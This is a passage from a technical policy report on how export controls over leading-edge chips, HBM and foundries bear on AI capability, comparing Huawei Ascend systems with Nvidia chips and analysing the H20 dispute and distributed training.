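# Which Kinds of AI Progress Escape Control over Leading-Edge Chip Fabrication

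## Chip supply chokepoints and what it would mean to escape them

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration to keep the most capable chips, and the tools for making them, away from China and several other countries. AI governance researchers have proposed using the same concentration for other purposes, such as slowing development they consider reckless or checking that developers keep to agreed rules.

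Leading-edge fabrication is the high-volume manufacture of chips with the newest generations of chipmaking technology. It is a chokepoint, meaning a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls everything after it. That control weakens if AI can advance without leading-edge chips. Developers might achieve this by spending more computing on each answer (inference scaling), training one model across distant sites (distributed training), using older or memory-rich chips, or finding algorithms that need less computing for the same result.

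### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights by running data through the network, measuring how far the output is from the target, adjusting every weight slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, each of which is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the number of operations used to build a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it.

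*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. Running the model for all its users generally takes many times more compute than training did, but running it for a single user may take very little. An actor without enough compute to train a strong model may therefore have plenty to run a copy of one that somebody else trained.

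An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, with thousands of small calculating units working side by side. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and analysts measure mixed stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents". A chip's usefulness also depends on its memory, because the calculating units must wait for data to arrive from it. Engineers call a task compute-bound when arithmetic limits its speed and memory-bound when memory does. Training tends to be compute-bound, while generating text tends to be memory-bound because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new piece of a word.

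### From sand to data centre

Chips begin as quartz sand, which specialist firms refine into silicon, grow into crystals and slice into thin discs called wafers. Very few companies control the steps that turn a wafer into a working accelerator.

Chip production starts with design. Nvidia, which owns no factories, held over 90% of the data-centre GPU market in the figures that Sastry and colleagues collected from 2021 to 2023. AMD, Google and China's Huawei also design accelerators. Nearly all designers use circuit-design software from three vendors: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

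A factory then builds the circuit on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and light of shorter wavelength can print finer detail. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes them. Both ASML and Nikon of Japan sell the previous generation, deep ultraviolet machines, which use light of 193 nanometres. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to export an EUV machine to China. A factory without EUV can still print fine detail by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but each extra exposure takes time and ruins some of the chips.

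Factories that make chips to other firms' designs are called foundries. Each generation of chipmaking technology, called a node, has a label in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The label no longer matches any physical length on the chip, but a newer node still fits more transistors, the chip's tiny switches, into the same area, and each uses less power. In 2020 TSMC had roughly 90% of the foundry market at 10 nm and below, and Samsung had the rest. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes accelerators for Huawei without EUV machines.

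High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data very fast. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared base with extremely dense wiring. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips, and outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) do the rest. Finally, an operator wires thousands of finished accelerators into a cluster inside a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them. Cloud companies own many of the largest sites and rent out computing capacity by the hour.

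This structure makes control possible for two reasons. Hardware is physical and can be withheld, whereas data, algorithms and trained weights are easy to copy. A newcomer also cannot quickly replace a supplier who refuses to sell, since EUV machines, for example, took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government that wants to shut a country out of leading-edge chips therefore needs the cooperation of a few firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, or legal power over them. The United States claims that power through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or tools.

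### The American controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued the original rule on 7 October 2022. It required licences to send China advanced accelerators and tools for making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below. The rule covered an accelerator only if it exceeded both of two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by offering versions of two of its products with slower chip-to-chip links, named the A800 and H800.

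BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test. Whether a chip needs a licence now depends on two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors of modern nodes. The strictest tier covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density test stops manufacturers from selling small, fast chips that buyers could combine into a large one.

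Neither measure includes memory. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began for chips of its density, but its memory was faster than the H100's. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* put high-bandwidth memory itself under licence, using a test based on data rate per square millimetre, and widened American jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

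Two rules followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system, but BIS never enforced it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers foundries. It presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip unless the designer has approved or authorised status with BIS, or the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

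Policy on finished chips then changed direction several times. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. On 13 January 2026 BIS opened a path for the H200, a chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, put the H20 at about a sixth of the H200's power and list the conditions for export. Exports must not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers, and shipments to China of a given product must stay within 50% of those to US users. Every chip must pass through a testing laboratory in the United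 States, where it incurs a 25% tariff. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing sometimes approved foreign chips only for firms that also bought a minimum of domestic ones.

All these rules covered the movement of goods, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. The law firm Wiley's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the case that prompted the government to act. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sold computing to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips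 to China.

BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. The requirement also applies to later changes of use, so an operator who bought chips for other customers needs a licence before using them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

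The rule's foundry provisions target a different workaround. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean daily ETNews, describes how Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split a design into chips below the transistor limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. For designers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a country of concern, or in any of five newly listed countries, the rule removes both routes that rely on a transistor count, leaving only approved or authorised status with BIS.

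Most of the rule took effect at once, on publication. The exceptions matter for anyone judging its results so far.

| Provision of the November 2026 rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Licence for chips going to data centres that serve companies from embargoed countries or Macau | 19 November 2026 |
| Licence for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with US headquarters | 19 November 2026 |
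| Fewer routes past the foundry presumption | 19 November 2026 |
| Formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | 19 November 2026 |
| End of a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way | about 19 December 2026 |
| Close of public comments | 19 January 2027 |
| Data centres already serving such companies must hold a licence or face future export restrictions | 90 days after taking effect, about 17 February 2027 |

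Johnson (2026) described the 90-day period as a window for pending chip sales in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, but the rule's text applies it only to existing computing services. So Chinese firms that were renting foreign clusters before November may still be doing so lawfully in early December 2026.

BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives chip designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Congress may add more rules. The House has passed a bill that would extend export-control law to remote access, and senators have proposed tracking chips after they are sold.

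### An accounting identity for compute

A single line of arithmetic connects these rules to AI capability:

effective compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of speed used × algorithmic efficiency

The first three terms multiplied together give the number of physical operations a developer's chips actually perform each second. The share of speed used is always below one because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability each operation yields, given the developer's methods and data. It has no natural unit, so researchers measure it relative to a reference year or model. Multiplying the product of all the terms by running time gives the total for a project.

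Running for 90 days at 35% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer whose methods need half as many operations for the same result could match that project in the same time with 5,000 H100s. A developer whose chips have a quarter of the peak speed would need 40,000 of them, if they also ran at 35% of peak.

Export controls affect two terms in the identity, the number of chips and their speed. The chip rules cap the speed of the chips a restricted developer can buy, and the rules on tools, memory and foundries limit how many substitutes it can make.

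| Development | Term it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Older or memory-rich chips | Accepts lower speed per chip and makes up for it with a larger number; faster memory raises the share of speed used | More chips, electricity, packaging and memory |
| Distributed training | Raises the number of chips that can work on one model | A lower share of speed used, because distant sites wait for each other's data |
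| Inference scaling | None directly; moves operations from training to inference | More chips for every user served |
| Algorithmic progress | Raises algorithmic efficiency | Skilled people and compute for experiments |

Inference scaling fits awkwardly because a developer has to apply the identity twice, once for training and once for inference. If only training compute is counted, a model that improves when it works longer on each problem appears to be more algorithmically efficient, since the same training run yields more capability. But the extra compute needed for inference offsets part of that gain, and that compute grows with the number of users.

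### Four questions about escape

A development can "escape" chip controls in several senses, and it may do so in one sense but not another. It may let a restricted actor, meaning a developer that cannot freely buy leading-edge chips, reach a fixed capability, such as the level of today's best models. It may let that actor keep up with the frontier as it moves, or run models at scale for millions of users or large numbers of automated agents. Developments also differ in whether they reduce the computing the actor needs or only make that computing harder for others to see.

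The first two answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose the restricted actor has a tenth of the leader's physical compute, and published research triples everyone's algorithmic efficiency each year. After a little over two years, the actor has as much effective compute as the leader has now, so it can train a model as capable as today's frontier models. But the leader has had the same improvements and still has ten times as much effective compute as the actor. Shared algorithmic progress eventually puts every fixed capability within the actor's reach, but it doesn't narrow this gap. In this case, the controls impose a capability lag, which is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when the restricted actor attains it.

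What counts as escaping the controls depends on their purpose. If they are meant to prevent a specific dangerous ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, a lag only delays it, though defenders may use the time well. If the aim is military or commercial advantage, the lag itself matters, and so does the capacity to run models in bulk. Tang and Tran find that American officials have not settled whether they mean to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it develops.

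### Controlling supply and detecting clusters

Detecting large AI projects is a separate lever from restricting chip supply. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as both excludable and detectable. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, and detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators in one system, and a data centre of that size draws conspicuous amounts of power. Supply control limits how many chips a user can get. Detection works on whatever chips the user has, and lets a government or a treaty partner find large projects and hold them to rules, including laws that attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

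Controls on chip supply can fail while detection still works, and the reverse. Smuggling gets around supply controls, but ten thousand smuggled chips in one building are still easy to find. A customer who rents chips legally may escape notice by spreading the work over many accounts. Distributed training mainly threatens detection, because a project that uses it needs at least as many chips as before. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened estimated that if a developer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, regulators would have to set their monitoring thresholds ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to compare behaviour across ordinary customers' accounts, which would reduce those customers' privacy. Some members replied that frontier projects are so much larger than routine ones that even a lowered threshold would affect few people.

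Older chips offer a way around supply controls, but a cluster of them must be larger and use more power than a modern cluster of equal performance, which makes it easier to spot. Better algorithms weaken both supply controls and detection, because they allow smaller projects that need fewer chips and are harder to detect. Whether inference escapes control depends on scale, since one copy of a model can run almost unnoticed on a small machine, while a service for millions of people needs large data centres.

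The November rule uses both levers, since it licenses chip sales according to how much computing a site supplies. Its threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. A Chinese developer renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would stay under the threshold at each site while using 7,000 chips in total. If it then joined the sites over the internet to train one model, they might or might not count as linked, since their owners would share only a customer. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment to BIS on the threshold and on how sites are added up.

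## Calculations from chip specifications: older nodes and memory

Anyone can estimate the disadvantage of working without the newest chips from the speed, memory and power figures that makers publish. This disadvantage is large for work limited by arithmetic and much smaller for work limited by memory.

### What a newer node buys

A newer process node makes transistors smaller and reduces the power they use, so one chip can hold more computing units and run more of them without overheating. The research group Epoch AI puts the density of N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, reaches 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead until 2030.

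A designer on the older node can compensate by using more silicon. A die, a single piece of silicon, can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, so the designer puts several dies into one package and links many packages into one system. This restores the total speed but does not reduce the energy per operation, and data must travel over longer connections as the system grows. Xu (2025) presented this approach as Huawei's strategy in a keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. He said that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time", so Huawei would build very large systems from the chips it could get.

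### CloudMatrix 384 against the GB200 NVL72

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one machine. It is usually compared with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell-generation chips in a single rack. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes a system of 16 racks, 12 for processors and four for the switches that connect them. Any chip can reach any other at nearly full speed, with less than 3% lost between servers.

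Nvidia lists 360 PFLOPS for its rack on 16-bit numbers (a PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second), but that figure can't be compared directly with Huawei's because it assumes that half of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Without that assumption, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists 2.5 PFLOPS per chip, or 180 for the rack. Xu gives up to 300 PFLOPS for the Huawei system.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
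|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Speed per chip | 0.78 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.3 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49 TB | 13.4 TB | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | about 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per PFLOPS | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW | 2.3 |

The Huawei memory figures are the 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s per chip from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, multiplied by 384. The 559 kW figure comes from Huawei, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Nvidia's specification page doesn't list its rack's power, so the 145 kW is based on Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which puts Huawei's system at 2.3 times Nvidia's power per operation. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives slightly worse ratios for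 Huawei, at 4.1 times Nvidia's total power and 2.5 times its power per operation.

It takes 3.2 Ascend chips to match the speed of one Blackwell. Matching 10,000 H100s, about 9,900 PFLOPS, would take 33 CloudMatrix systems (about 12,700 chips drawing 18 MW) or 55 Nvidia racks (about 4,000 chips drawing 8 MW). At an assumed price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $9 million a year. That is small compared with the price of the chips. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, at roughly $40,000, so 4,000 of them would cost about $160 million. A country with spare generating capacity can supply the extra power.

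Silicon is harder to obtain. The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while Blackwell's two dies are close to the maximum size. For the same speed, Huawei therefore needs about 2.5 times as much chip area, all made without defects. CloudMatrix 384 is also weak evidence that China can make such systems without foreign factories, because Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found dies made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix.

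### The Ascend 950 generation

Huawei's next generation of chips relies far more on SMIC. It comes in two versions that use the same silicon but different memory. The Ascend 950PR, on sale since early 2026, has cheaper and slower memory. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for generating text and for training. Huawei's actual products fall short of the announced figures in several respects.

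| Per chip | 910C | 950PR, announced | 950PR on the Atlas 350 card | 950DT, announced | 950DT in the Atlas 950 cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers, TFLOPS | about 780 | not given | not given | not given | 486 |
| Speed on 8-bit numbers, TFLOPS | about 1,500 | 1,000 | not given | 1,000 | 919 |
| Speed on 4-bit numbers, TFLOPS | not supported | 2,000 | 1,560 | 2,000 | 1,783 |
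| Memory, GB | 128 | 128 | 112 | 144 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Links to other chips, both directions added, TB/s | 0.78 | 2.0 | not given | 2.0 | 1.68 |

The Atlas 350 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, except for bandwidth, which comes from the market researcher TrendForce. The cabinet figures come from the product page for Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* and are divided by the cabinet's 64 chips. That page lists systems of up to 1,024 chips, whereas Xu had announced 8,192.

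The 950DT is slower than the 910C, the chip it replaces, on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks this was probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Four years after the H100 came out, the 950DT has about half its arithmetic speed. But the 950DT's memory is faster than the H100's, and its links are more than twice as fast as the 910C's.

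The power figures follow the same pattern. Huawei rates a full cabinet at about 100 kW, or 3.2 kW per PFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, which is worse than CloudMatrix's 1.9. But each kilowatt provides about 2.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 2.2 in CloudMatrix and 4.0 in Nvidia's rack. The 100 kW may be the most the cabinet's supply can deliver rather than its normal draw, in which case both results understate the new machine's efficiency. Either way, Huawei gave up arithmetic performance and kept memory bandwidth, which is a good trade-off for some work.

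### Why generating text waits for memory

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The chip has to read the weights again for each one because the storage right beside its calculating units is too small to keep them. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that memory can deliver per second, therefore caps the speed of a single piece of text:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

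DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is a convenient example. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Zuo and colleagues, it has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. At one byte per weight, the chip reads 37 GB per token.

Nvidia's H20, the chip it designed to fit under the American limits, has 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s in the official specifications that appear in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Nvidia gives the H100 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s. The limits are:

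- H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 37 GB = 108 tokens per second
- H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 37 GB = 91 tokens per second

Arithmetic speed alone would allow far more tokens per second. Each weight takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 74 billion. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, enough for 4,000 tokens. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion, half the figure in Nvidia's datasheet, which again assumes skipped zeros. That is enough for about 26,700 tokens. While writing a single text, the H100 therefore uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity, and the H20 is 19% faster despite having less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed.

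Neither chip can hold the whole model on its own. Eight H20s have 768 GB of memory, 97 GB more than the weights need, but eight H100s have only 640 GB, which is not enough. Spreading the work evenly over several chips raises the memory limit and the arithmetic limit by the same factor, so the comparison between the two chips does not change.

### Batching and stored context

Commercial services usually process many conversations in a batch, so the chip reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token of each conversation. A larger batch needs more arithmetic but no more time to read the weights, so at some batch size arithmetic becomes the limit. If all the conversations use the same 37 GB of weights, that happens at 37 conversations on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Beyond that point, the H20's total output stays at 4,000 tokens per second, and the H100 overtakes it at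 about 45 conversations.

In a mixture-of-experts model, different conversations need different experts, so a larger batch also makes the chip read more weights. If the batch needs all 671 GB, each of these numbers rises about eighteenfold, and the H100 takes the lead only at about 800 conversations. Engineers avoid this by spreading the experts across many chips. Zuo and colleagues used 160 Ascend chips for text generation and put one expert on each of the 320 dies, so each die reads only its own expert and applies it to tokens from many conversations. This requires constant traffic between chips, which is why both Huawei and Nvidia sell systems with fast internal links.

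Batching cannot remove a different kind of reading. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, the model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token. Engineers call this store the KV cache (for "key-value"). The chip reads a conversation's entire store for each token it adds, and no two conversations share one, unless they begin with the same text. With both kinds of reading included, the time for one step, in which every conversation in the batch gains a token, is at least the larger of these two:

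- (bytes of weights + batch size × bytes of stored context) ÷ memory bandwidth
- batch size × operations per token ÷ arithmetic speed

As the batch grows, the weights matter less and less, and total output approaches a ceiling of memory bandwidth divided by the stored context of one conversation. Suppose, as a round number, that the model stores 100 kB per token of context. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then has a store of 10 GB. The ceiling is 400 tokens per second on the H20 and 335 on the H100, both far below what arithmetic allows, so the H20 wins at every batch size. At 4,096 tokens the store shrinks to 0.4 GB and the memory ceilings rise to about 9,800 and 8,200. The H20 hits its arithmetic limit of 4,000 first, and the H100 can produce twice as much. (These figures leave out the arithmetic on the stored context itself, which would favour the H100 somewhat.)

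The store also takes up memory. The spare 97 GB in eight H20s would hold only nine conversations of 100,000 tokens, but more than 230 conversations of 4,096 tokens. Memory capacity therefore limits batch size, which in turn limits how much of the chips' arithmetic capacity a service can use.

Model design can change these results without any change in hardware. DeepSeek's models compress the stored context with a method called multi-head latent attention, which Zuo and colleagues say shrinks it by up to 93.3%, or about fifteenfold. If the 100 kB in the example already includes this saving, a model without it would have to read 6 GB per token at a context of 4,096 tokens. The ceilings would then be about 650 tokens per second on the H20 and 550 on the H100, which puts the H20 ahead again. In *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala concludes that compression gets more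 work out of China's older chips but also widens the lead of the newest ones on short and medium contexts, because arithmetic speed starts to matter there.

Measurements fit the calculation fairly well. With 96 conversations per chip and contexts of 4,096 tokens, Zuo and colleagues generated 1,943 tokens per second per Ascend chip with DeepSeek-R1, and each user received a token about every 49 milliseconds. With eight conversations per chip, users waited only 15 milliseconds per token, but output fell to 538 tokens per second. They cite a published result of 2,172 tokens per second on the H100 with batches of 128. The Ascend chip thus reached 89% of the H100's output with 76% of its arithmetic speed and 96% of its memory bandwidth. Huawei tuned the Ascend system but took the H100 result from published work, and the batch sizes differed, so the 89% is probably too high. *The H20 Problem*,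 a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the 910C at about 60% of the H100 for inference.

At 2,172 tokens per second, the H100 performs about 160 trillion operations per second on the model's weights, or 8% of its peak. Somala gives typical figures of about 10% for generating text and 30–50% for training.

### Training and reinforcement learning

Training makes much better use of a chip's arithmetic capacity because the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel each time it reads the weights. Working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights adds more arithmetic. Prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, also processes existing text in parallel, and Huawei sells the 950PR, with its slower memory, for that stage.

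The H20 does badly at training. It can perform 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, compared with 989 trillion for the H100, so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s if both ran at the same share of their top speed. The H20s would probably run at a smaller share, because splitting the job among more and weaker chips means they have to exchange more data. Chips that train a model together must combine their adjustments to it after every step, and when the model is too big for one chip, they must also pass intermediate results to each other within each step. According to Epoch AI, each 910C can send 0.4 TB/s to the rest of its system, and each Blackwell chip can send 0.9 TB/s.

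Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train language models to reason through problems, mixes memory-bound and compute-bound work. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and a training step makes successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference and mostly memory-bound, while the training step is compute-bound.

How well older chips perform depends on how a run divides its time between generating attempts and updating weights. Suppose a run on H100s spends 80% of its time generating and 20% updating. On the same number of H20s, generation would take about a sixth less time if memory bandwidth is the limit, but updates would take 6.7 times as long, so the whole run would take twice as long. The H20s would finish first only if updates took up less than about 3% of the original time. Memory-rich chips are more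 useful to a developer who also has some fast ones, because the H20s can generate attempts while the H100s update the weights.

### From logic to memory

A restricted developer needs leading-edge logic much less for memory-bound work. The Ascend 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed, and SMIC can make its logic without EUV machines. It has the same memory bandwidth as the H20, so in the DeepSeek-R1 example it has the same limit of 108 tokens per second for a single text.

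But the 950DT reaches that bandwidth only with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and nearly all of the world's supply comes from the three firms that the American controls of December 2024 were meant to cut off from China. With the slower memory of the 950PR, the limit drops to 43 tokens per second. Huawei calls both types of memory its own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheap type common in phones. It thinks Huawei made two versions to save scarce HBM for the work that needs it most, and it considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. In a podcast on the H20 decision, Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) suggest that HBM and chipmaking tools may matter more than Nvidia's chips.

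Memory-bound work therefore avoids the chokepoint in leading-edge fabrication but depends on another, the supply of HBM. That dependence would end only if China made HBM in quantity or developers found model designs that read less from memory. Epoch AI points out that such designs would also help everyone who uses Nvidia's chips.

### The dispute over the H20

The American limits on finished chips counted only arithmetic performance, and the H20 has 15% of the H100's. The Institute for Progress pointed out in April 2025 that, as a result, a buyer in China needed a licence for high-bandwidth memory sold by itself but not for the same kind of memory attached to an H20.

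*The H20 Problem* argued for stopping H20 shipments when Chinese firms had ordered about 1.3 million of the chips. It noted that developers had begun to use inference to build models, through reinforcement learning and model-written training data, as well as to run them. It also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 took factory capacity from a better chip for an American buyer. For the long term, it proposed either restricting any data-centre chip packaged with controlled memory or adding memory bandwidth to the control thresholds. Somala adds that inference chips stay useful much longer than training chips, so each year of delay leaves China with a stock that stays useful.

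The case for selling Nvidia's chips to China depends on what Chinese firms would do otherwise. Firms that cannot buy from Nvidia may turn to Huawei, and Epoch AI describes how their heavy use improves Huawei's products by exposing software faults that engineers can then fix. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "right behind us". If he is right, a ban would be costly and of little use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* disputes his estimate because Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips.

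The Institute for Progress replied that Beijing can create demand for Huawei whatever the United States sells, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Later events support this. Tang and Tran found no sign that approval of the H200 had changed China's push for domestic chips, and they expect China to use the imports until its own factories can make enough.

*The H20 Problem* and Somala both say the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which is almost exactly the ratio of their memory bandwidths. By the calculations above, that figure is right for long contexts and small batches, but wrong for short contexts in large batches, which are common in consumer chatbots, and very wrong for training. The comparison has mattered less since January 2026, when BIS opened a path for the H200, which doesn't share the H20's weakness in those cases.

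### What specifications leave out

Software can matter more than any of the hardware ratios above. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis measurement in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is much younger than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek reportedly gave up an attempt to train a model on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. Comparing specifications therefore probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform today, though its software could improve faster than its factories.

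Specifications also describe only the chips that work. Defects fall roughly at random on a wafer, so the share of good dies shrinks exponentially as dies get larger. In Epoch AI's illustration, a process that yields 70% good dies at 137 square millimetres, the size of a phone chip, yields 12% at 800 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, and about 35% of the 950's smaller dies. When defective dies are counted, the disadvantage of an older node can therefore be well above the factor of 2.5 in chip area.

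Using more chips also means more breakdowns. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a training cluster of 12,700 Ascends would have a failure about every three and a half hours, and a cluster of 4,000 Blackwells about every eleven hours. Large Huawei systems also need many optical connections between racks, which are less reliable than the short copper cables inside a rack. Xu says that Huawei has made its optical links a hundred times more reliable, but he gives no failure rates.

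The share of peak speed that a large system reaches is harder still to predict. CloudMatrix 384 lets all its chips communicate at full speed at once. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot do this for thousands of chips, so the larger Atlas systems pass distant traffic through shared connections that may become congested. The 2 TB/s that Huawei advertises per chip probably counts both directions, so each chip can send about 1 TB/s into the network, but data may reach the far end more slowly. Huawei has not published the figures needed to calculate how much more slowly, such as the data rate between two halves of the machine.

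## Experiments in training one model across distant sites

A developer that cannot put enough fast chips in one building may still have many chips spread over several buildings. In distributed training, one owner trains a single model on separate clusters, while in decentralised training many owners contribute machines over the internet. Slow links between sites are the main obstacle to both, but since 2023 researchers have found ways to train while sending far less data between sites.

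### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The usual way to train on many machines at once is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the current batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to adjust it. The machines average their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy and move on to the next batch. The copies stay identical, but at every step the machines must exchange a list as long as the model itself:

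time per exchange = 2 × number of weights × bits per number ÷ link speed

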